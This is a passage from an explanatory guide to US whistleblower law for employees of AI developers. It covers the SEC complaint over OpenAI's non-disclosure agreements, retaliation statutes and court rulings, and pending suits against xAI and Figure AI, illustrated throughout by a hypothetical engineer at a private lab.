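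### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with employees. Their law firm was Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, through which they also sent a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes the complaint as recently filed at that point, so it probably dates from June. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Kohn, said that it sought an investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose.

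The letter became public on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists the four violations the letter alleged. The letter cited earlier SEC orders to support each allegation.

| What the letter alleged about OpenAI's agreements | Orders it cited |
| --- | --- |
| Non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC | Brink's (2022) |
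| Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016), Guggenheim Securities (2021), Brink's (2022) |
| Staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained the violations | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) |
| Staff had to waive whistleblower awards | BlueLinx and Health Net (2016), BlackRock and HomeStreet (2017), Gaia (2023) |

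These are allegations, and no court or regulator is known to have found that OpenAI broke the rule. The firm calls them "documented violations", but it represents the people who made the allegations. The agreements that the whistleblowers sent to the SEC might contain exceptions or definitions that the letter doesn't mention.

If the letter describes the agreements correctly, its complaint about waiving awards is the strongest, because the SEC had penalised such waivers many times and did so again in the Foot Locker case. The consent requirement also closely resembles KBR's. The J.P. Morgan precedent fits the secrecy complaint less well, since that clause bound clients who had settled disputes with their broker. But the same reasoning applies to employees, because someone who may not reveal an agreement cannot show the SEC that it is unlawful.

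The letter also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as requiring agencies such as the SEC to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed that argument but did not change Rule 21F-17.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to do four things:

- make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement
- make it tell all current and former employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC
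- fine it for each improper agreement
- direct it to correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created

The letter argued that OpenAI's reforms should not exempt it from a penalty. The SEC fined KBR even though that company had also corrected its wording and agreed to contact US employees who had signed the old version.

Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, adds that the firm wanted the SEC to pay awards to people who report illegal agreements. Luskin worked for the firm, so her article is best read as the firm's own account. An award requires sanctions of more than $1 million, but most of the penalties in the table of orders were far smaller.

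### What happened afterwards

OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The policy doesn't settle the matter, because the SEC has penalised companies whose agreements didn't allow reporting even though their policies did.

On 1 August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked three questions and wanted answers by 15 August:

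- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could it provide the new versions?
- How many employees had asked the company since 2023 for permission to give information to federal authorities, and had it agreed?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

If employees had asked for permission, the records would show how the consent clause worked in practice. If none had, OpenAI could say that the clause had no practical effect, while critics could say that it had discouraged people from even asking. OpenAI is not known to have answered Grassley's questions publicly. He was the senior member of the minority party on the Senate Budget Committee, so he could not force the company to reply.

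Grassley also connected the agreements to a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of the model GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date. Employees told the newspaper that the company had "squeezed" the process. If OpenAI had described that testing differently to its investors, the employees who ran it would have been well placed to report the discrepancy, but the agreements could have kept them from telling the SEC.

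That same day Altman posted that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees and its right to cancel vested equity. In October the company published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. These changes address much of what the whistleblowers complained about, but outsiders who haven't seen the full text of the new agreements can't tell whether the consent and award clauses are gone.

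The SEC is not known to have taken any public action over OpenAI's agreements. That does not clear OpenAI, since the SEC's order against Foot Locker came almost two years after Foot Locker stopped using its clause. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act until about May 2029 on agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024.

A fine would probably matter little to OpenAI. At Foot Locker's rate, OpenAI would owe $1 million for 1,000 faulty agreements, and it was recently seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Notifying everyone who had signed would help potential whistleblowers more. KBR had to make reasonable efforts to send such a notice, but Foot Locker's order did not require one.

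### Five clauses

Debevoise advises companies to check for restrictions on reporting in employment, separation and equity agreements, staff handbooks, training materials and tender documents. Tender documents matter at private labs, where a tender offer may be an employee's only chance to sell shares. Each of the following invented clauses could appear in the exit agreement that Larkfield offers its engineer.

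**Prior consent.** An agreement might say, "The Employee will not disclose confidential information to any third party without the Company's written consent." Although the clause doesn't mention the government, it applies to the SEC, which is a third party, and makes no exception. Brink's, a security company, paid $400,000 in 2022 over similar wording, which it backed with a threat of $75,000 in damages. The clause would be acceptable if another part of the agreement clearly let the engineer go to the SEC without asking the company first.

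**Notice to the company.** "If a government agency contacts the Employee, she will inform the Legal Department before responding." The employee could still answer, but Larkfield would learn that she was talking to the SEC, and many people would stay silent to avoid that. This clause probably violates the rule. In 2023, Activision Blizzard, a video game company, paid $35 million to settle charges that included its use of a similar clause.

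Some agreements reach the same result by asking departing employees to state that they have filed no complaint. Goodwin's *Employers Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection* (2023) reports that the property company CBRE used such a statement and that the SEC considered it to have an unlawful chilling effect. If Larkfield required this statement, an engineer who had already reported the company would have to lie, reveal her report or give up the money. The SEC objected to a similar statement for that reason in a January 2025 order against the investment firm Two Sigma, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Penalizes Investment Adviser Two Sigma for Impeding Whistleblowing*.

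**Non-disparagement.** The clause reads, "The Employee will not make any statement that could harm the Company's reputation." Rule 21F-17 does not stop Larkfield from using this to keep her from criticising it in a newspaper. But telling the SEC that the chief executive lied to investors would also harm the company's reputation, so the clause needs an exception for reports to the SEC. In 2016 the SEC fined NeuStar, a technology company, $180,000 over a clause that barred former employees from disparaging it to regulators. Anyone who broke it could lose all but $100 of their severance pay. The NeuStar order is arguably a better precedent for the OpenAI complaint than the Brink's order, which was mainly about confidentiality.

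**Award waiver.** "The Employee may communicate with any government agency but waives any payment that results." This clause is the easiest of the five to judge because Foot Locker's agreements had the same kind of waiver. Larkfield could lawfully ask for a narrower waiver, such as one covering further claims for money from Larkfield itself, since the SEC pays awards from its own fund. If the engineer had already signed the broad version, she could probably still claim an award, because the Securities Exchange Act voids agreements to waive its protections.

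**A general carve-out.** "Nothing in this Agreement limits any right that the Employee cannot lawfully waive" is a carve-out, the lawyers' term for an exception, but it is too vague to be much use. The engineer would already have to know the law to understand which rights it protects, and it would not reliably fix a clause elsewhere in the document that requires consent or notice. A good carve-out says that she may report possible violations to the SEC and give it information without telling Larkfield or asking permission, and that she may keep any award.

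Even a well-written carve-out has to be in the employment agreement itself, not only in a company policy. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw told its staff in a 2017 policy that they could talk to regulators, but did not change its employment agreements until later. It also required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaints in order to receive certain deferred pay. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, according to Goodwin.

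An unlawful clause doesn't cancel the rest of an agreement. Even if Larkfield's waiver of whistleblower awards is void, the engineer must still keep the company's training methods secret from competitors.

### What the rule does not cover

Rule 21F-17 protects communication with SEC staff, but not with the press, the public, other companies, researchers elsewhere or even the investors. If the engineer told one of the misled funds that the slide was false, Larkfield could sue her for breach of contract, and this rule would not protect her. Some other laws protect reports to other agencies or discussions with colleagues, and their limits differ.

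Many AI employees wanted more protection than Rule 21F-17 provides. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff and others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff go public if no adequate anonymous way of reporting existed. Agreeing would mean giving up rights that companies keep under the rule.

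The rule protects communication about a possible securities law violation, so it might not cover an employee who told the SEC only that a model was dangerous, without suggesting that the company had misled an investor. A clause that blocks all contact with the SEC is still unlawful, because it also blocks reports of fraud.

An employee probably can't enforce the rule herself, because the SEC states that only it may bring an action for a violation. If Larkfield put an award waiver in the engineer's exit agreement, she could report the clause to the SEC but could not sue over it. Separate laws against retaliation determine whether she could sue if Larkfield punished her for reporting.

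An employee sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement could still use SEC Rule 21F-17 to defend herself. Charles Erhart, an auditor at a San Diego bank called BofI, copied internal documents and reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators. The bank sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. In 2017 a federal judge let him argue that enforcing the agreement would be against public policy, and cited Rule 21F-17 among the reasons. Erhart still had to show that it was reasonable to take the documents he took.

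### Taking documents

An employee who is allowed to report to the SEC may still be liable for copying company files indiscriminately. In 2011, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states considered the case of Mary Cafasso, who suspected her employer, a unit of General Dynamics, of cheating the government. Shortly before losing her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, much of it irrelevant to her claim. The court held her liable for breaching her confidentiality agreement. It was willing to suppose that public policy might excuse taking some documents, but said it would not excuse so "vast and indiscriminate" an appropriation. Her case arose under a different whistleblower law, but a court could easily reason the same way about a report to the SEC.

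The Larkfield engineer maintains the access logs as part of her job, so keeping the few pages that show the early use of the two models would be much easier to defend than copying the whole system. Taking the models' weights would be very hard to defend, because she doesn't need them to prove the slide was false. Alternatively, she could take nothing and tell the SEC which logs to demand and where Larkfield stores them.

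### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

Much of what an AI safety employee knows could be a trade secret, which is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Test results, training methods and details of security systems may qualify. Companies can sue people who disclose trade secrets, and the government can prosecute serious cases.

Congress created an immunity for whistleblowers in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

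- She makes it to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer.
- She makes it in confidence.
- Her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents that a person files under seal, meaning the public cannot read them. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she keeps it out of the public file.

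This is much broader than Rule 21F-17 in one respect, because it applies to any suspected violation of law, whether or not it involves investors. An engineer who thought her company was ignoring its published safety framework, in breach of California's law, could give the details to the state's attorney general in confidence.

The immunity is narrow in other respects. It doesn't cover disclosure to a journalist, however serious the danger. It mentions only trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. It doesn't excuse breaking the law to get the information, for example by entering a system without authorisation.

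The single-purpose requirement can force an employee to defend a lawsuit for some time before the immunity helps her. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit because it was not yet clear what he had taken or whether he had used it only to report a violation.

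Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in any agreement about confidential information that they have made or updated since the law took effect, or to refer there to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee for taking trade secrets, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her.

Luskin reports that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto thought OpenAI's agreements might violate this law too. If the problem was a missing notice, OpenAI would lose those extra remedies against the staff concerned, but the law provides no fine. The notice is still worth looking for in an agreement, because it states plainly that employees may disclose a secret to the government.

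## Working out who is protected from retaliation

Suppose the engineer at Larkfield stays in her job. In July she emails her manager to say that the slide the funds saw was false, and she names the two models. Two weeks later Larkfield fires her. She has told nobody outside the company.

Federal securities law gives her no retaliation claim because each of its two retaliation statutes has a condition that she doesn't meet.

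### The two federal statutes compared

Section 806 protects internal reports because Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, where managers had dismissed warnings from their own staff. Congress passed Section 21F after the 2008 financial crisis to bring more tips to the SEC.

The table follows the text of the statutes, which appears in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* and on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site. OSHA, part of the Labor Department, receives complaints under Section 806. Where the text is silent or the SEC has added a condition, the table follows court rulings and SEC rules.

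| | Section 806 | Section 21F(h) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers covered | Reporting companies, subsidiaries whose accounts they consolidate, credit-rating organisations, and the contractors and agents of these | Any employer |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, someone at the company with power to investigate, a federal agency, or a member of Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
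| Subject matter | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders | A possible violation of the securities laws |
| Deadline | 180 days | Six years from the retaliation, or three from when the employee knew or should have known the key facts, and never more than ten |
| Forum | The Labor Department, then federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days | Federal court from the start |
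| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway | The statute sets none. Courts often ask whether the employee would have kept her job but for the report |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs |
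| Arbitration | An employment agreement cannot require it | An employment agreement can usually require it |

Section 806 has a very short filing deadline, and an employee who sues without first filing a complaint with OSHA will lose. Proskauer's *Colorado Federal Court Dismisses SOX and Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claims Emphasizing Administrative Prerequisites* describes a September 2025 ruling against an anti-money-laundering officer at the payments company Sezzle, who said she had told the company about violations of financial crime laws. The judge dismissed her Section 806 claim because she had never filed it with OSHA, and her Dodd-Frank claim because she had not given the SEC any information while she worked at Sezzle.

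On a strict reading, the longer deadline in Section 21F usually gives an employee three years to sue, not six. The statute joins the six-year and three-year limits with the word "or", and the three-year limit runs from when she knows or should know the relevant facts. An employee usually knows at once that she has lost her job and why.

Arbitration is private, so a dispute about unsafe testing might never produce a public record. Section 806 voids any advance agreement to arbitrate retaliation claims brought under it. Section 21F has no similar clause, and federal appeals courts in Philadelphia (2014) and New York (2019) sent Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration.

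### *Digital Realty v. Somers* and the written report

Paul Somers was a vice-president at Digital Realty, a listed company that owns data centres. He said the company fired him in 2014, shortly after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not gone to the SEC and did not pursue a claim under Section 806, according to Midpage's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act instead, relying on a 2011 SEC rule that extended the Act's protection to people who reported only to their employer.

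Somers had a reasonable argument under the statute. It defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation to the SEC, but Section 21F(h) also forbids retaliation for disclosures that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires or protects, and many of those are internal. Somers argued that this clause would have almost no effect if the employee also had to tell the SEC. The US government agreed in its brief, which the SEC has published, that "whistleblower" had its ordinary meaning in this part of the statute.

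In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against him. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) reports that the vote was 9-0 and that the Court struck down the SEC's rule. Justice Ginsburg called the definition "clear and conclusive", according to the ABA Journal. She also found a use for the disputed clause, which protects an employee who reports to both the SEC and a manager if the company, unaware of the SEC report, fires the employee for the internal one.

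The SEC rewrote its rules in 2020 to match. Under Rule 21F-2(d), an employee qualifies for protection only if she gave the SEC information in writing before her employer retaliated and reasonably believed that the information concerned a possible securities violation. The act for which the employer punished her must also relate to what she reported to the SEC.

Someone who meets these conditions is protected even if the employer is private. The SEC brought its first retaliation case in 2014, against Paradigm Capital Management, an investment adviser. After its head trader told the firm that he had reported it to the SEC, the firm removed him from that role and took away his supervisory duties. Paradigm paid $2.2 million to settle the retaliation charge and others about its trading.

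### Why staff at private labs fall between the statutes

Larkfield is not a reporting company or a subsidiary of one, so Section 806 doesn't apply. The engineer emailed her manager and not the SEC, so she is not a whistleblower under Section 21F.

She could have avoided the problem by writing to the SEC before she emailed her manager. But even then, an employee of a private lab may have less protection than one at a listed company. Suppose she writes to the SEC on Monday, emails her manager on Tuesday and keeps quiet about the first report. Larkfield fires her over the email. At a listed company, Ginsburg's reading of the clause would protect her. At Larkfield, Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't protect the internal email, so the clause wouldn't either. She would have to prove that Larkfield fired her for reporting to the SEC, even though it didn't know she had done so.

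An employee of a private lab who wants Dodd-Frank to protect what she says at work may therefore need to let her employer know that she has reported to the SEC. This requirement is uncomfortable because the law also allows her to report anonymously.

*Digital Realty* is hard to fault as a reading of the statute, but it creates a poor incentive. A company can usually correct a false statement sooner and more cheaply if employees report it internally first. Yet at a private lab, federal law protects an employee who goes straight to the SEC but not one who reports only to the company.

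### Subsidiaries, listings and shareholder counts

Section 806 protects some employees of unlisted companies because their employer belongs to a listed group. The version in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) doesn't mention subsidiaries, and employers used this omission to get cases dismissed. In 2010 Congress extended the section to any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information appears in a reporting company's consolidated accounts.

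xAI fits this description. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and listed four months later, so xAI's engineers gained protection for internal reports. A minority investment doesn't have the same effect. Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI but does not consolidate its accounts, so OpenAI's staff gain nothing from Microsoft's listing.

The date protection starts can decide a case. Section 806 applies once a company has registered a class of securities under Section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, or once Section 15(d) requires it to file reports. In a public offering, this normally happens when the registration statement takes effect, just before trading begins. Filing the statement is not enough. Other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley apply to a company with a pending registration statement, but Congress did not use that wording in Section 806. For example, an Anthropic employee might tell her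 manager on 5 November 2026 that a sentence in the prospectus is false and lose her job five days later. Even if Anthropic had published its filing and was about to sell shares to the public, Section 806 probably would not yet cover the company.

If Anthropic had waited until December to fire her, she would have a much better case. The statute bars a covered company from discharging an employee because of her report, and Anthropic was a covered company by then. Anthropic could argue that the November report was not protected when she made it, but the text does not expressly require the company to have been public at that time.

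A company can also become a reporting company without choosing to. Section 12(g) requires registration when a company has more than $10 million in assets and a class of its shares has either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind, which contributed to Google's and Facebook's decisions to go public.

AI labs can stay below the current limit quite easily. The count leaves out people who received their shares as pay under an exempt plan, and a fund with hundreds of investors normally counts as one holder. A private lab may therefore be below the limit even if thousands of its employees own shares. Section 12(g) registrations are public, so an employee can look for one on the SEC's website.

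Staff who work abroad have little protection under either Dodd-Frank or Section 806. In 2014 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a Dodd-Frank claim by a Siemens compliance officer in China, because Congress had not extended the retaliation provision to events outside the United States. Courts have often read Section 806 the same way. A researcher in a lab's London office would depend mainly on British law.

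### Contractors of listed companies

Section 806 forbids a listed company and its contractors from retaliating against "an employee". In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide whose employees this protects. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds filed reports with the SEC but had no employees. Lawson had complained that the firms overstated their expenses, and Zang had objected to a draft registration statement.

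In *Lawson*, the Court held by six votes to three that the statute protects a private contractor's own employees. It reasoned that otherwise almost nobody in the mutual fund industry could report fraud safely. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that a babysitter could now sue a parent who worked for a listed company. Justice Ginsburg wrote the Court's opinions in both *Lawson* and *Somers*. Oswald's *Somers Retreads the Logic of Lawson* compares the two opinions' literal readings, which widened protection in *Lawson* and narrowed it in *Somers*.

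Many AI developers sell services to listed companies, but lower courts have not read *Lawson* as protecting everything a private contractor's employee might report. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private contractor said that his employer was overcharging Merck, the listed drug company. A federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed the case because the employee had reported fraud against Merck, not fraud by Merck against its shareholders. Other trial courts have since required a similar link between the report and fraud by or on behalf of the listed company.

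If Larkfield supplied models to a listed bank, that would therefore do little to protect its engineer, because she reported that Larkfield had lied to its own investors. She would have a better argument for protection if she had reported that Larkfield was helping the bank mislead its shareholders about how safely the bank used AI.

*Lawson* is more useful to people who work for outside evaluators. Suppose a listed developer hires a private firm to test its models and then misreports the results to shareholders. An employee of the testing firm who complains to her supervisor about the misreporting is reporting fraud by the listed client, in connection with work she did for that client. Anthropic's listing may have given employees of its outside evaluators a federal claim they did not have before.

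### Reasonable belief and complaints about safety

Both statutes require an employee to reasonably believe that the conduct breaks one of the relevant laws, but she does not have to be right. She must actually believe it, and a person with similar training and experience who knew the same facts must be able to believe it too. A machine-learning engineer is therefore not held to a securities lawyer's understanding of the law. In 2011 the Labor Department's appeals board decided that an employee under Section 806 need not prove each element of fraud, such as materiality or scienter, and several federal appeals courts have followed that decision.

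But her belief has to be about a kind of violation that the law covers. Proskauer's *SDNY Dismisses Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Claim for Lack of Protected Activity and Causation* reports a case that failed partly because the employee identified no specific law the company might have broken. A Tennessee court likewise read Dodd-Frank as protecting only "certain kinds of whistleblowers who report certain kinds of violations" (quoted in Proskauer's *Tennessee District Court*, 2017).

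The closest precedent for AI safety staff is *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corp.* (2014). Christian Nielsen worked for a subsidiary of AECOM, a listed engineering company, and complained that a colleague was approving fire-safety designs without proper review, though lives could depend on them. The federal appeals court in New York accepted the lenient standard for reasonable belief but ruled against him because he had not plausibly explained how the lapse amounted to fraud on AECOM's shareholders.

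The Larkfield engineer's email could fail in the same way. If she had written, "Two models went into use before they passed the tests, and somebody could get hurt," she would have reported a danger and a breach of company policy, but a judge might see no securities issue. If she had added, "We told the funds in June that this never happens," she would also have reported a possible fraud. Even at a listed company, protection could depend on that one sentence. Employees can't always add it, because those who run the tests often don't know what the finance team has told investors.

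Section 806 also protects employees who report wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The victims of wire fraud need not be shareholders, so an employee of a listed developer who reported that the company was lying to customers about its safeguards to win their business might qualify. Courts disagree, and some require a connection to shareholders whichever law the employee cites. Section 21F is narrower because the information must relate to the securities laws.

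Warnings about the future are even harder to protect. In 2020 the Labor Department's appeals board ruled against a credit union employee who had complained that the credit union's procedures were inadequate. Proskauer's *ARB Rules That Complaints About Theoretical Violations Are Not Protected Whistleblowing Activity* explains that the board considered the violation only theoretical. The case arose under a separate part of Dodd-Frank that covers consumer finance, so it is only an analogy. The board has accepted that Section 806 can protect an employee who reports a fraud that is about to happen. But safety staff often warn that a practice will eventually lead to a disaster, which is very different from reporting an imminent fraud on shareholders.

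### Proving why the company acted

Companies seldom admit that they fired someone for reporting misconduct. They cite poor performance or a reorganisation, and the employee has to show that her report played a part.

Trevor Murray analysed mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his published research reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his research, and UBS fired him in February 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under Section 806. The federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

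In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to show that his supervisor bore him ill will. It was enough that his report contributed to the decision to fire him, unless UBS proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. So if Larkfield were listed and its chief executive sincerely felt that the engineer was no longer "a team player" after her email, his lack of hostility toward whistleblowers would not be a defense.

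Murray has not yet benefited much from his victory. The case went back to the appeals court, which threw out the verdict again in February 2025 by two votes to one. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The majority thought this wording would let jurors find for Murray even if his report had not contributed to the decision, and it ordered a new trial. No second verdict is known. The standard still favours employees, but Murray's case had lasted 13 years when the appeals court ordered the new trial.

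### Back pay for the engineer

Suppose the engineer, who earned $400,000 a year, is out of work for exactly one year. Under Section 806 she would receive $400,000 in back pay, and under Section 21F she would receive double that, $800,000. The table applies these sums to different versions of her story, leaving out interest and legal costs.

| What she did before Larkfield fired her for it | If Larkfield is private | If Larkfield is listed |
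| --- | --- | --- |
| Emailed only her manager | Nothing | $400,000 under Section 806 |
| Telephoned the SEC | Nothing | $400,000 under Section 806 |
| Wrote to the SEC | $800,000 under Section 21F | $800,000 under Section 21F, or $400,000 under Section 806 |

She could bring both claims if Larkfield were listed. Zuckerman Law, which represents whistleblowers, suggests filing the OSHA claim first and later moving it to federal court to maximise the recovery. But a court would be unlikely to award her $1.2 million for the same lost year.

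If she had earned $150,000 in another job during the year, the figures would fall to $250,000 and $500,000. If she had no other earnings, but shares worth $600,000 would have vested that year and a court counted them as back pay, she could receive $1 million under Section 806 or $2 million under Section 21F. Courts have less experience doubling the value of shares in a private company, which is uncertain.

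Section 806 can be worth more than Section 21F, despite the lower back pay, because it allows special damages. Several appeals courts have held that these include compensation for emotional distress or a damaged reputation. Section 21F lists nothing similar. An engineer whom no other lab will hire might value that compensation more than double back pay.

### What state law adds

If Larkfield is in California, the engineer has a good claim after all. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids any employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute or a regulation. Securities fraud violates a federal statute, so her email to her manager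 is protected.

The California law is broader than the federal statutes in other ways. It protects employees who are fired because their employer thinks they might report, and it applies even if reporting problems is part of their job, as it is for many safety staff. The burden of proof is much like the one in *Murray*. Since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of the report, and Larkfield acted within two weeks. She would normally have three years to sue. She could recover her lost pay, but not double that amount. Through a related claim for wrongful discharge, she could also recover damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages.

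Arbitration is the main weakness, because federal law generally overrides state attempts to keep employment claims in court. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in San Francisco refused to send a retaliation suit by former SpaceX employees to arbitration, but only because a federal statute exempts disputes about sexual harassment. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit* explains that the employees had circulated an open letter objecting to the founder's social media posts. A safety engineer with the same kind of agreement but no harassment claim could not use that exemption.

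California's frontier AI law can protect employees whose complaints concern only danger. Since January 2026, it has protected certain employees of the largest developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, including to a manager. Congress has passed no comparable law. The California law covers only staff whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The Larkfield engineer maintains access logs, so a court might decide that she doesn't qualify.

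Protection therefore depends heavily on location. New York also protects internal reports of illegal conduct or serious danger to the public. Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Its courts protect workers fired solely for refusing to commit a crime, but that protection does not cover someone who only reported one.

### The criminal statute

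Retaliation can also be a federal crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who intentionally harms a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. Harm includes interfering with the person's job. Congress added this provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but did not limit it to listed companies, so it applies to Larkfield's managers.

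The criminal provision would not help the engineer who emailed only her manager. If she had gone to the FBI about the slide, a prosecutor could charge whoever fired her for it, but she could not bring the charge herself, and prosecutors rarely use the provision. It also requires proof of intent to retaliate, which a civil whistleblower claim under Sarbanes-Oxley does not require after *Murray*. Its practical value is probably that a company's lawyer can point to the risk of prison when a manager wants to fire someone who has talked to federal agents.

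### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Kim's case is an example of a safety complaint that nobody has connected to investors. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 9 June, makes five claims, all under California law, and everything in it is an allegation.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He says he began warning colleagues and managers in December 2024 that the company spent too little on safety and that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In August 2025 he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination by the model, and he later presented his findings to Elon Musk. Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, allegedly said "AI safety is useless". On 15 September Ba told Kim that his safety project was "not working out" and fired him.

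Neither federal statute would have helped him much. xAI was still private when it fired him, and Section 806's deadline would have passed on 14 March 2026 anyway, almost three months before he sued. The complaint does not describe any report to the SEC. It does accuse xAI of misrepresenting Grok as safe and unbiased, but to consumers rather than investors.

Under California law, Kim has to show reasonable cause to believe that he was disclosing a violation of the law. The complaint cites a federal ban on distributing information about weapons to people who intend violence, state consumer law, and a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. xAI could argue that the AI provision is a statement of policy, which a company can't violate, and that Kim's warnings about weapons concerned things Grok might do. He can answer that his discrimination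 report described what the model was already doing. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's account, suggests that a win for Kim could strengthen protection for employees who raise safety concerns internally.

Much may depend on Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. According to the complaint, he told Ba that there was no basis for the dismissal and heard Ba give changing reasons for it. xAI's lawyers will probably point out that Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president a week before he sued, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. No ruling in the case is known as of early December 2026.

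### Robert Gruendel's suit against Figure AI

Figure AI is a private company that develops humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says the company fired him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints". He also says he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Newsio, 2025). Figure AI denies the allegations and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

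Gruendel's case is closer to Larkfield's than Kim's is, because it involves something investors saw. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* says that Gruendel accuses Figure AI of weakening a detailed safety roadmap after showing it to prospective investors and completing a funding round that valued the company at $39 billion.

As with any broken promise, a fraud claim would depend on whether managers already meant to cut the plan when they presented it. Gruendel would not have to prove that for a retaliation claim, since a reasonable belief is enough. But if he raised it only with Figure AI's managers, federal law would not protect him, just as it would not protect the Larkfield engineer, and he would need state law. No court appears to have ruled on the merits yet.

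### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of the gap. Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and House members introduced a matching version. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Reporting to a manager would be enough to qualify, and employers could not use an employment agreement to waive these rights.

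The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, which Grassley and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in March 2025, would extend Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only to their employer, reversing *Digital Realty*, and would stop employers from forcing these claims into arbitration. The bill is not specific to AI.

The SEC bill would have protected the Larkfield engineer from retaliation for her email about the slide, with double back pay as a remedy. It would not protect a colleague who reported a dangerous model if the company had not lied to investors about it. The AI bill would cover the colleague if the danger was specific enough, and probably the engineer too, since she reported a violation of federal law in connection with AI.

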